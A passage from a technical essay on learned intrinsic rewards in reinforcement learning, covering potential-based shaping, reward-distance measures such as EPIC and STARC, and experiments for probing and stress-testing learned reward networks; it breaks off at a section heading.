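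Bayes-optimal behaviour takes speed into account, because every wasted episode lowers the lifetime return. But it sets a standard for the reward and the learner together. An agent that starts with a random policy can't walk straight to A in its first episode, however good its reward is, so part of any shortfall is due to the learner. The reward may also be compensating for the learner. In one experiment, Lidayan and colleagues trained agents on a bandit with ten pulls per lifetime and two levers, which gave a reward with probability 0.1 and 0.9. Early in training, the agents tried both levers too often. A bonus for pulling the first lever that had given a reward, added as potential-based shaping, sped up the outer training without changing its final result. When the same bonus was added directly to the reward, agents learned to stick with the worse lever whenever it happened to give a reward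 first. Someone who saw only the bonus would probably think it was meant to prevent exploration, when it was there to correct a learner that explored too much.

None of these works applies its test to a learned intrinsic reward. Mikulik and colleagues tested policies, and the others analysed rewards that people had designed or derived. The closest is Zheng and colleagues' comparison of their agents' learning curve with the hand-written strategy, but that comparison can't distinguish a fitted rule from a stored sequence. Testing for a fitted rule in Random ABC would be easy, since the optimal decisions are known and the reward network is small. Testing for a general rule is harder, because it requires first choosing the wider distribution. All of these tests also evaluate a reward by the behaviour it leads to, but reward functions with very different values can lead to the same behaviour.

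## When do two reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

Suppose two outer loops start from different random weights and produce two reward networks for the four rooms. Given the same history, one network outputs 0.45 at a step where the other outputs 0. This difference may or may not change how agents behave. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a kind of difference that never changes which policies are best, and later researchers used their theorem to build distances between reward functions. The theorem and the distances are hard to apply to learned intrinsic rewards, because these rewards depend on an agent's whole lifetime and are meant to change how well it learns.

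### Adding a potential

Extra rewards can easily change what an agent ought to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of course slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 on every move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move towards the goal earns an extra 3 and moves away get no extra reward or penalty, one move forward and one back earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 in a more complicated bicycle task, where their agent rode in circles around its starting point.

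The remedy is to charge the agent for moving away as much as it earned for approaching. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, its potential. A potential-based shaping reward is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

According to the theorem, adding F to the task's reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if the task has finitely many states and actions, the next state and the reward do not depend on anything before the current state and action, and F uses the agent's discount factor, γ. If γ is 1, every policy must also end up in a final state with no further reward, and the potential there must be 0.

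Suppose a chain has three states, s0, s1 and s2, with a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching s2. If s1 has a potential of 0.5 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the reward for the first move changes from 0 to 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the reward for the second changes from 1 to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The return from s0 is still 0.9, because 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The proof generalizes this cancellation. The agent gains the discounted potential of s1 on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. Along any path, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, which leaves only −Φ at the starting state and a term for the far future that discounting shrinks to zero. The agent can't change the state it is already in, so every option there loses the same amount:

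$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return after taking action a in state s, and Q′ is the same quantity with shaping. If the agent could also wait in s1 for a step, moving on would be worth 1 and waiting 0.9 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, they would be worth 0.5 and 0.4. The gap is 0.1 in both cases, so moving on is still better. Klassen points out that the equation holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

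The theorem's converse is that any added reward that isn't potential-based makes a completely different set of policies optimal in some task. In a particular world, though, many other changes to the reward leave the optimal policies unchanged. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares two rewards for a 3-by-3 grid. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth taking a penalty of 1 to avoid a cell with a penalty of 4. An investigator who compared only the behaviour of agents trained without slipping would wrongly conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

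### Distances that ignore shaping

Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential-based shaping. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), is zero for equivalent rewards. The first step is to canonicalise each reward, which means converting it to a standard form that shaping doesn't affect:

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big]$$

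S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, drawn from distributions the investigator chooses. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s′. The reward for entering s′ goes up and the average reward for leaving it goes down by a matching amount, so the first two terms cancel the change. The third term cancels any change in the potential of s, and the last removes any constant shift.

The second step is to sample many transitions and compute the correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposed ones.

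Suppose that any transition ending in s2 has a reward of 1, and that the random states are equally likely to be any of the chain's three states. The original rewards (0, 1) and the shaped rewards (0.45, 0.5) both become (−1/3, 2/3), so the distance between them is zero. But the averages include a jump from s0 straight to s2, which the chain doesn't allow.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how badly an agent can do by optimising the wrong reward. If π_A is optimal for reward A and π_B for reward B, then the return under A that an agent loses by following π_B is at most

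$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

K depends on how well the sample covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. Neither policy may make any transition, at any time, more than K times as often as that transition occurs in the sample. With a discount of 0.9, the bound multiplies the distance by 160, and also by K and the size of the reward, so only a very small distance guarantees much. But the bound also holds for environments with other transition probabilities, as long as the sample covers them.

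In one experiment, a point in a maze had to get around a wall to a goal. Four algorithms each learned a reward from synthetic data based on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also wrote a reward called Mirage to break the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They trained new agents on each reward and measured the agents' true return in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

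| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
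| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return, even after the wall moved. Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of them if the sample contains only random moves, because random moves, unlike the mixture of random and expert moves, rarely reach the distant spot.

The two adversarial rewards came from algorithms that train a policy and a reward together. Those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did very badly. LIRPG also trains each reward network alongside a single policy, so a good score for that policy doesn't show that its reward would help a new agent.

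EPIC compares rewards on impossible transitions, where the outputs of any learned reward network may be arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), proposed a distance called DARD, which replaces EPIC's random next states with states that are likely under a model of the environment. This keeps most of the comparison close to the rewards' training data. They report that for learned rewards, DARD predicts the performance of trained policies better than EPIC does, as long as the environment's dynamics stay similar. However, a DARD distance applies only to one environment and similar ones.

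A large EPIC distance between two rewards does not guarantee that optimising one will do badly under the other. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, so every policy earns the same return and no reward can be harmful. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the transition probabilities in advance and measuring losses relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Their distances also standardise both rewards before comparing them. They prove upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a large distance means that some policy can do well under one reward and badly under the other.

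All of these distances need data from the relevant transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where the data cover only a small share of those transitions, as is normal with lifetime histories.

### A reward that depends on the whole lifetime

The definitions above assume that a reward depends on a state, an action and the next state. A reward network with a memory fits that form only if the state includes the whole history, as it does in the work of Lidayan and colleagues.

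The number of states then becomes enormous. In Random ABC, an agent can visit the three objects in 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, sequences over 50 episodes, even ignoring the steps in between and the objects' values. No sample can cover more than a tiny fraction of these histories, so the constant K in the EPIC bound would be extremely large.

EPIC also fails for a more basic reason, which is that canonicalisation pairs each state with unrelated next states. A history from episode 1 can't become a history from episode 40 in one step, and an LSTM has no output for such a jump because it reads one sequence from the beginning. DARD avoids many of these pairs by sampling next states from a model of the environment. But that model would have to describe the task distribution, and testing whether a reward transfers requires a comparison that still holds when the distribution changes.

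Differences in value between options in the same state remain usable, because shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every option. After a given history, an investigator can therefore compare the total intrinsic reward for going to A with the total for going to C, as Zheng and colleagues did for one lifetime in Random ABC. A walk of k steps collects γᵏΦ(end) − Φ(start) from shaping. Both walks start in the same state but end at different objects, so the comparison is free of shaping only if the potential is zero when the episode ends.

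*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) applies EPIC to intrinsic rewards. An agent learns a set of skills, each with its own intrinsic reward, and the method then searches for the skill whose reward is closest to a new task's reward. These rewards depend only on the current and next states, so the problem of history doesn't arise.

### The discarded part may be the useful part

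Shaping does not change the optimal policies, but it can greatly change how fast an agent finds them. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. In the chain, those values are 0.9 for s0 and 1 for s1. With this potential, moving on earns 0 in both states, while waiting earns −0.09 in s0 and −0.1 in s1. An agent could choose correctly by looking only at its next reward, even though the EPIC distance between the shaped reward and the original is zero.

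*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potential as its initial estimate of each action's value. The result covers algorithms that store such estimates. For them, shaping gives a new agent prior knowledge, so an outer loop that rewards fast learning would favour it. If a learned reward were the extrinsic reward plus excellent shaping, a distance that ignores shaping would be zero, even though the outer loop had made learning faster.

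A distance can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose in one Random ABC lifetime A is worth −0.3 and C is worth 0.2. Within the first episode, the extrinsic reward favours C, but the Bayes-optimal strategy tries A first. A reward that makes A the best choice in that episode has a different optimal policy from the extrinsic reward, so it can't be the extrinsic reward plus shaping. Its distance from the extrinsic reward would be greater than zero because it encourages exploration.

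A learned reward's distance from the extrinsic reward is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness. Comparing two learned rewards makes more sense, for example to check whether two outer runs reached the same solution. But even two rewards at a distance of zero could produce very different learning curves.

### Potentials that depend on history

Several researchers have extended the theorem to richer kinds of state. Eck and colleagues, for instance, defined potentials over an agent's beliefs in 2016, for agents that see only part of their environment. Lidayan and colleagues define them over everything the agent has observed in its lifetime:

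$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The potential φ might be the number of different cells the agent has visited so far, or how certain it is about the world. They prove that adding such a bonus never changes which behaviour is Bayes-optimal, and that any bonus without this form will change it in some problem. The proof uses the same cancellation as before. Because the history includes rewards, the proof also requires that the learner receives the bonus separately, outside the record of observations.

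Taken literally, the definition allows any bonus. A history has only one predecessor, so for any bonus F one can set φ to 0 at the start and compute each later value as φ(h_t) = (F(h_t) + φ(h_{t−1}))/γ. This works even for the bonus that led Lidayan and colleagues' bandit agents to stick with the wrong lever. The definition also needs a condition on the final term of the sum, γᵗφ(h_t). With a potential built this way, that term equals the discounted total of every bonus so far, so it doesn't shrink to zero. The proof is sound if the potential stays bounded or, in a lifetime of fixed length, returns to zero at the end. Lidayan and colleagues set it to zero at the last pull in their bandit experiment.

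For a fixed lifetime, a bonus is harmless shaping if its discounted total is the same whatever the agent does. An investigator could test a learned reward by subtracting some multiple of the extrinsic reward and checking whether the discounted total of the remainder is the same across many scripted histories. The rewards in Random ABC would almost certainly fail this test, since an agent that keeps visiting B collects negative rewards throughout. Failing wouldn't make them bad rewards, because the theorem applies to a learner that maximises its lifetime return. The agents of Zheng and colleagues maximise the return of each episode, so they need a reward that makes them take later episodes into account.

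Lidayan and colleagues have a second theorem for ordinary agents that learn one task. If the potential is bounded and never decreases during training, then after some point any policy that maximises the shaped return is also nearly optimal for the real return. This is because a bounded potential that never decreases must eventually almost stop changing, and from then on the bonus can't give any policy a noticeable advantage.

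They tested this in Mountain Car, where a car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other.

- When they rewarded the car for its distance from the valley floor, it learned to avoid the goal and collect more bonus.
- When they used that distance as an ordinary potential, the optimal policy was safe, but learning didn't improve, possibly because the car lost the bonus each time it rolled back.
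- When they used the greatest distance so far (smoothed over time) as the potential, the car reached the goal sooner and didn't exploit the bonus.

The reward that Zheng and colleagues found for the four rooms might roughly fit this form. If the potential is the number of different cells the agent visited before it first reached the goal, it never decreases and can't exceed the number of cells. However, the proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, and episodes in the four rooms end at the goal. If the potential stops rising at 60, for example, a discount of 0.9 makes the bonus −6 on every later step, so the bonus itself would favour short episodes. Lidayan and colleagues correct for this by giving all the remaining bonuses on the last step. The theorem also doesn't specify when the guarantee starts, and a lifetime of 200 episodes could end before then.

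Curiosity bonuses don't fit directly, because prediction errors go up as well as down. Lidayan and colleagues split such a bonus into two potentials, the error of a fixed model on the current state and the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of transitions. In an eight-state world with a noisy television, agents with a large enough curiosity bonus watched the television and earned almost no real reward. Agents given the split version found the real reward sooner than agents with no bonus. A person has to design this conversion for each bonus, and to do it for a reward network they would first need to know which parts of its output track novelty and which track learning.

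### Bonuses that the agent has to pay back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) works without such an understanding of the bonus. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalised it. The agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. If the discount is 0.9 and the agent earned bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps of a three-step episode, PBIM subtracts 1.79 on the last step. The discounted sum is then 1 + 0.45 − 0.81 × 1.79, which is zero after rounding.

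Forbes and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the bonus at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. A reward network that takes only the past as input meets this condition. The general version, generalized reward matching (GRM), can subtract each bonus earlier, for example ten steps after the agent receives it.

They tested the methods in DoorKey, a grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The basic bonus was a count bonus that reset every episode. The table gives the results for the setting in which this bonus changed the optimal policy most often. The methods in the last three rows also subtract the average bonus, so that the agent doesn't learn to treat the end of an episode as bad.

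| Added reward | Training steps to converge | Mean episode length afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Count bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, bonus paid back at the end | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, paid back after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, paid back after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

By the theorem, every row except the count bonus has the same optimal policies. Yet the agent without a bonus never learned the task, and agents with the GRM bonuses learned it well, so the whole benefit here came from shaping. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays best, but not that the agent will find it. The PBIM agent settled on a policy that took about 51 steps, although one of about 37 was available and PBIM doesn't make the longer route optimal. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the long delay before PBIM takes back its bonus can mislead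 the agent too much. The evidence is limited because the spread they report is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not across separate training runs.

Applying PBIM to a learned intrinsic reward would raise two problems. First, PBIM preserves a task's optimal policies only if the agent still receives the task's own reward, and the agents of Zheng and colleagues train without it. Second, Lidayan and colleagues consider it inappropriate to cancel a bonus for information at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still valuable in the next one. In the Random ABC lifetime where A is worth −0.3, an agent that fully maximised its rewards, including the cancellation, would go to C in the first episode, as the extrinsic reward alone favours. It would try A first only until it learned that the bonus is cancelled.

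## Which experiments reveal what a learned reward responds to?

A frozen reward network turns a history into a number, so an investigator can test it without looking inside by changing one thing in the history and checking whether the number changes. Running a written history through the network takes seconds, while training new agents on it can take millions of steps. The quick tests are worth doing first because they suggest what to look for when training agents.

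### Scripted histories

Suppose we want to know why the reward network for the four rooms rewards an agent for entering a cell X in the bottom-right room. The reward could depend on whether the agent has been to X before and whether it has already found the goal in another cell. The table shows the reward that three simple rules would give for entering X after each of the four possible histories. The novelty bonus is 1/√N. The fixed map always gives 0.4 for X. The explore-then-exploit rule gives 1 for any new cell until the agent finds the goal, then rewards only returning to the goal.

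| | Goal not found yet | Goal found elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X never visited | Novelty 1, map 0.4, explore-then-exploit 1 | Novelty 1, map 0.4, explore-then-exploit 0 |
| X visited 24 times | Novelty 0.2, map 0.4, explore-then-exploit 0 | Novelty 0.2, map 0.4, explore-then-exploit 0 |

A useful summary is how much more reward the network gives for a new cell than for an old one before the agent finds the goal, minus the same difference afterwards. This is 1 for the explore-then-exploit rule and 0 for the other two. It would also be 0 for a network that gave 0.3 less reward for every cell once the agent had found the goal.

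The four histories should differ only in the agent's earlier visits and the extrinsic reward. Reaching the goal normally ends an episode early, so a network that counts steps could distinguish the two columns by episode length. A walk written to arrive at some cell on step 100, when the episode ends anyway, avoids this. Setting the last extrinsic reward to 1 or 0 then gives two histories that differ in a single number, and both could have happened in training. For the rows, the agent can make its 24 earlier visits to X or to a cell Y at the same distance. Shaping can move reward from one step to another, so it's safer to compare the total intrinsic reward to the end of the episode, for walks that start and finish in the same places.

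A stored tour of the rooms could also pass this test if X happened to be the next stop. The investigator can detect this by repeating the test for many cells, after the agent has visited the rooms in different orders. Only the explore-then-exploit rule rewards every unvisited cell, because a tour rewards one region at a time.

Scripted histories can also mislead if they are more orderly than the histories in training. Every new agent in training moved at random, so nothing constrained the network's output for an agent that walks in straight lines in its first episode. Recording real lifetimes and editing them is probably better than writing histories from scratch.

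The two-by-two test for the hidden goal is only a proposal. The closest published test on a learned intrinsic reward is in Random ABC, where Zheng and colleagues fed chosen action sequences to their network. Altered inputs have exposed a flaw in another kind of learned reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network that learned to copy the true reward of a small grid world. The copy closely matched the true reward on transitions from the training environment but gave significantly different values in an altered one, where it would have led an agent to reach an object that destroys the goal and earn a true return of 0.

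### Counterfactual trajectories

An investigator who scripts the behaviour to compare can test only the ideas they already have. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses a search to choose the comparisons. Each one pairs a short stretch of behaviour from a trained policy with another that starts in the same state but has different actions, and gives the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a person can guess that the reward penalises swerving.

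The search scores a candidate pair on six criteria:

- validity, which is high when the two rewards differ a lot;
- proximity, which is high when the two paths are similar;
- diversity, which is high when the pair differs from earlier pairs;
- state importance, which is high when the pair starts where the policy strongly prefers some actions;
- realisticness, which is high when the alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, as a trained policy's behaviour would;
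- sparsity, which is high when both stretches are short.

The total is a weighted sum. The best search method, Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization, adapts the tree search used in game-playing programs. It tries every state in the original trajectory as a starting point, completes alternatives with random actions, scores the resulting pairs and builds the alternative path one action at a time. A faster method makes the policy deviate from the original path three times, then lets it continue as usual.

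Wehner and colleagues tested this on a grid world in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. An algorithm had inferred the reward from expert behaviour. They trained a small neural network on 800 pairs of paths and measured how well it predicted the rewards for unseen pairs from 46 hand-made features of each path. Tree search produced the most informative pairs and random choice the least. Giving validity a high weight helped most. But the correlation between predicted and actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, which leaves about 64 percent of the variance unexplained. They suggest several reasons, including noise in the reward and information lost in the features. They studied only one reward in one environment and didn't ask people to read the explanations, so it's unclear how much a person would learn from such pairs.

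The method doesn't seem to have been applied to learned intrinsic rewards, and it would need two changes. Both stretches would have to start from the same network memory as well as the same state. The search would also have to change one part of the history and compare the rewards in a later part. In Random ABC, for example, it could send the agent to A or C in the first episode and then compare the rewards for an identical walk to A in the second.

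Even then, a search for large differences in reward will mostly find what the reward responds to and rarely what it ignores. If the reward network for the four rooms ignores a second goal, two histories that differ only in that goal get the same reward, so the search would tend to skip them. A script that adds a second goal would show this immediately.

### Changing the memory and the world

An investigator can also intervene while an agent is learning. Zheng and colleagues do not report any of the four interventions below, so the outcomes described here are predictions about what each intervention would mean.

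One experiment is to **erase the reward network's memory**. Suppose an agent found the goal in episode 12. At the start of episode 100, the investigator resets the network's memory to its starting values but leaves the agent's policy alone, so the agent will probably walk to the goal again. If the network stored the discovery in its memory, it should go back to rewarding new cells, then stop as soon as the agent next reaches the goal. If its rewards don't change, it doesn't need a memory of the discovery.

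In training, an empty memory always came with a random policy, so this reset creates a combination that never arose there. A less extreme version copies in the memory from episode 100 of another lifetime, in which the goal was in a different room. If the rewards then favour that room, the memory must contain information about the goal's location.

Moving the first value swap tests whether a learned reward depends on the episode count. In Non-stationary ABC, A and C swap values every 250 episodes, and the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before a swap. If the first swap were moved to episode 400, a network that counts episodes would still output a negative reward just before episode 250, and the agent would loosen its policy needlessly. In the worst case, the learned reward would then steer the agent to the wrong object, which gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, until the real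 swap. That would lower the return by 300 over 150 episodes, in a lifetime with a maximum return of 1,000.

A network that responds only to extrinsic rewards would do nothing at episode 250 and would start to penalize the old object after its first −1. A network with general caution would keep the policy slightly random throughout. A fourth possibility is that the network responds to a long run of identical successes, in which case it would also act as if a swap were coming near episode 250. Forcing the agent to visit the wrong object once, in episode 150, would distinguish this network from one that counts episodes, because the visit breaks the run without changing the count. Every swap in training came on schedule, so a network that anticipates one at episode 250 may fit the training tasks well, but its rule isn't general.

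An investigator could **add pure noise** by placing a screen in one room that shows a random colour at every step. This adapts the noisy television to test learned rewards. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) recounts an experiment on hand-designed curiosity in which a television with a channel that the agent could change drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned the task. If a learned reward stays high near the screen after many visits, part of it probably works like a surprise bonus. A low reward is harder to interpret because the network never saw a screen in training. It may have learned to discount noise, or it may just not respond to the colours. A low reward therefore means little unless the training worlds also contained screens.

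**Removing the goal** from four rooms can show whether a learned reward responds to time or to coverage. The extrinsic reward is then always 0, and once the agent has visited every cell, its history is unlike any in training. The network might keep rewarding movement between rooms, reward one cell most, or reward everything equally. To find out what triggers a change in the reward, the investigator can compare a scripted agent that visits every cell within five episodes with one that stays in the top-left room for 20. If the reward for new cells drops at the same episode for both, the network is tracking time. If it drops only for the first agent, the network is tracking coverage.

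### Training fresh agents

None of these tests shows that the reward helps an agent learn. To test that, researchers have to freeze the reward, train agents with new random policies on it, and measure how much extrinsic reward they earn. Zheng and colleagues, Pappalardo and colleagues, and Metoyer did this with learned intrinsic rewards.

The agents have to be new because some rewards, like the adversarial ones in the maze, work only for the policy that trained alongside them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons between clips of behaviour. When they gave the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it performed better, but new agents trained on the finished reward performed worse. They suggest that the comparisons then contained mostly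 good behaviour, so the reward gave poor guidance to an agent that was still acting at random.

The cause was visible in a grid world with two rooms, where the original agents rarely entered the outer room and the reward network sometimes gave it spuriously high values. Some new agents did substantially better than the original ones, and almost as many did substantially worse. Averaging five reward networks removed the failures without changing how well the original agents did. Rewards trained over many lifetimes should be less prone to these spurious values, because every lifetime starts with a random policy.

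Training length also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that its repaired rewards could train new agents and mostly still worked when training ran longer, but it recommends training for as many steps as the repair used. For the four rooms, that suggests testing at 200 episodes and separately at, say, 400.

### Controls and measures

A better learning curve than the extrinsic reward alone can have dull explanations, which controls can rule out.

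A constant reward is the simplest control. Suppose the agent receives −0.1 at every step in the four rooms. With the agents' discount of 0.9, the return is about −0.65 for an episode that reaches the goal on step 10 and about −1 for one that runs for all 100 steps. This reward encourages the agent to reach the goal quickly, although it contains no information about the rooms. If the learned reward is negative on average, some of its benefit may come from the same effect.

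A shuffled-reward test gives each agent the learned rewards that another agent earned at the same step of its own lifetime. The rewards keep their size and timing but no longer depend on what the receiving agent does. If agents still do about as well as with their own rewards, the learned reward must have helped in some way other than by responding to their behavior, perhaps by keeping their policies random for longer.

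A hand-designed bonus is a fair control only if someone has tuned it. Kayal and colleagues used weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 for their four intrinsic rewards, which came partly from earlier work and partly from a grid search. An investigator who uses thousands of training runs to learn a reward should also use some to tune the bonus.

Metoyer's experiment has the most careful controls of the three, though it includes neither a constant nor a shuffled reward. Its reward is a formula with 12 parameters. The agent has four "needs", which it relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box. The reward is the fall in a weighted sum of the squared needs. Metoyer searched for the parameters with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that adapts where it samples, and gave a random search the same budget. He then trained 20 new agents per reward on each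 task and scored them by their average success rate over all of training.

| Reward added to the task's own | DoorKey score | DoorKey solved | UnlockPickup score | UnlockPickup solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.286 | 8 of 20 | 0.003 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.603 | 17 of 20 | 0.006 | 0 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 20 of 20 | 0.073 | 1 of 20 |
| Found by random search | 0.867 | 20 of 20 | 0.294 | 3 of 20 |
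| Found by CMA-ES | 0.837 | 20 of 20 | 0.349 | 8 of 20 |

Both tasks involve fetching a key and opening a door, and both were used in the search. The searched rewards clearly beat no bonus and plain novelty, but they didn't differ reliably from each other, so the more sophisticated search had no measurable benefit on these tasks. A hand-designed reward had the highest score on DoorKey. The three best CMA-ES candidates scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower when Metoyer retested them on fresh seeds, probably because the search had picked them partly for lucky runs.

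Success rates don't show how an agent explored. Kayal and colleagues measured the share of positions and observations an agent visited, the entropy of its policy, and how long it took to find the reward for the first, second and third time. Their results show that one measure isn't enough. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for behaving in ways that a classifier can tell apart, reached the highest coverage in most of the environments with compact observations, but generally had the worst return. In DoorKey, an agent rewarded for keeping its policy random found the goal sooner than the ICM agent but took longer to reach it a third time.

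In an empty 16-by-16 room, ICM agents needed about 8,900 steps on average to find the goal once and 18,300 to find it three times. DIAYN agents, before they received any extrinsic reward, needed about 12,700 and 327,000. The 327,000 average hides enormous variation across the five runs, but the contrast makes sense because nothing rewarded those agents for returning to the goal.

Regret measures both problems at once. It is the difference between the return an agent earned and the return it could have earned. Suppose the goal in the four rooms is ten steps away, and each agent is compared with one that knew the goal's location from the start. An agent that finds the goal in episode 12 and then walks straight to it has a regret of about 4, from the 11 failed episodes. If another agent finds it in the same episode but takes 30 steps every time afterwards, its regret is higher by 64. Both agents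 have the same time to first success, and the second may well have better coverage. In Random ABC, regret can be measured against the Bayes-optimal return of 19.38, so that an agent isn't penalized for lacking information it couldn't have had.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose new agents train on 100 randomly sampled tasks and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

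$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

If n tasks produce no failures, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, which is about 3 percent for 100 tasks. Getting the bound below 1 percent takes 299 tasks without a failure, and getting it below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

Small experiments give much weaker evidence. In Metoyer's table, 20 successes out of 20 are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 83 percent. That figure comes from a two-sided interval, and the one-sided bound used above would be 86 percent.

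The bound covers only the distribution that the tasks came from, and it doesn't rule out a failure that is rare there. In Random ABC, for example, the optimal rule skips C when A gave more than 7/16. A rule that skips C only when A gave more than 0.5 differs from it in about 3 percent of lifetimes, and a sample of 100 lifetimes would include none of those about 4 percent of the time. An investigator who knows where the rules differ should sample those cases on purpose.

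The result also applies to only one reward network, and a second outer run could find a reward that fails where the first one worked. Testing on more tasks from Non-stationary ABC, however many, would not show how the reward responds to a swap at episode 400.

### Agents that exploit a flaw

A reward can pass all of these tests and still contain a flaw that no agent has found yet. Metoyer tested this by retraining agents in a version of DoorKey where taking an action that normally does nothing was enough to set all four needs to zero.

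The agent receives the searched reward for reducing need, so the total over an episode can't exceed the starting level of need, 0.64. Without the reset, an agent earned most of this by exploring, picking up the key and opening the door. With the reset, one button press gave it all the remaining reward. The number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4, and the score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with no added reward.

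Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 percent of steps, compared with 14.3 percent for a policy that chose among the seven actions at random. Their policies stayed close to random. It is plausible that the button used up the reward more than it attracted the agents, leaving nothing to draw them to the key. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found a similar failure with a hand-designed reward of this type, even though solving the task was still the best policy at every setting it checked. Adding a modest penalty for the reset restored performance on the task. Capping the total reward therefore doesn't prevent this kind of failure, and neither does ensuring that the optimal policy solves the task.

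The search could not have protected against the reset because no candidate reward was exposed to it. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable shortcuts to the worlds used in the search.

The networks of Zheng and colleagues may also have flaws. They receive every episode ending as an input, so if the reward in Non-stationary ABC does depend on a count of episodes, an agent that could end episodes at will could advance the count. An arctangent limits their output to about 1.57 per step, but an agent could still earn a discounted total of up to 15.7 per episode from a spot where the network happened to give the maximum.

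An investigator could look for flaws in a learned reward by training a stronger learner than the original on the intrinsic reward alone, for much longer than one lifetime, while recording the extrinsic return. If the intrinsic return keeps rising while the extrinsic return falls, the agent has found a flaw, and its history shows where. The original agents may never find such flaws in ordinary use because they learn slowly and live briefly, but someone who reuses the reward with a better learning algorithm could run into them.

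## Can the inside of a reward network be read?

A scripted history can expose a flaw only if someone thinks to write it. If an investigator could read a reward network's rule from its weights and memory, the rule would suggest which histories to try. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to read a learned intrinsic reward this way, though the networks of Zheng and colleagues look like easy candidates because their memory has only 64 units. Zheng and colleagues plotted their networks' outputs, and Pappalardo and colleagues judged theirs by how often agents succeeded.

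*MetaCURE* (2020) also plots the outputs of its intrinsic reward, using a toy task with a hidden goal. The reward depends on the errors of learned prediction models. Early in training across tasks, it behaved roughly like a curiosity bonus. Later it was large in the regions where goals could lie, and *MetaCURE* interprets this as evidence that the reward had implicitly learned the task distribution. Like the pictures from the four rooms, these plots show where the reward is high, but several different rules could have produced them.

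The methods below were developed on other learned functions, so how well they would work on a learned intrinsic reward is partly guesswork.

### Which inputs matter?

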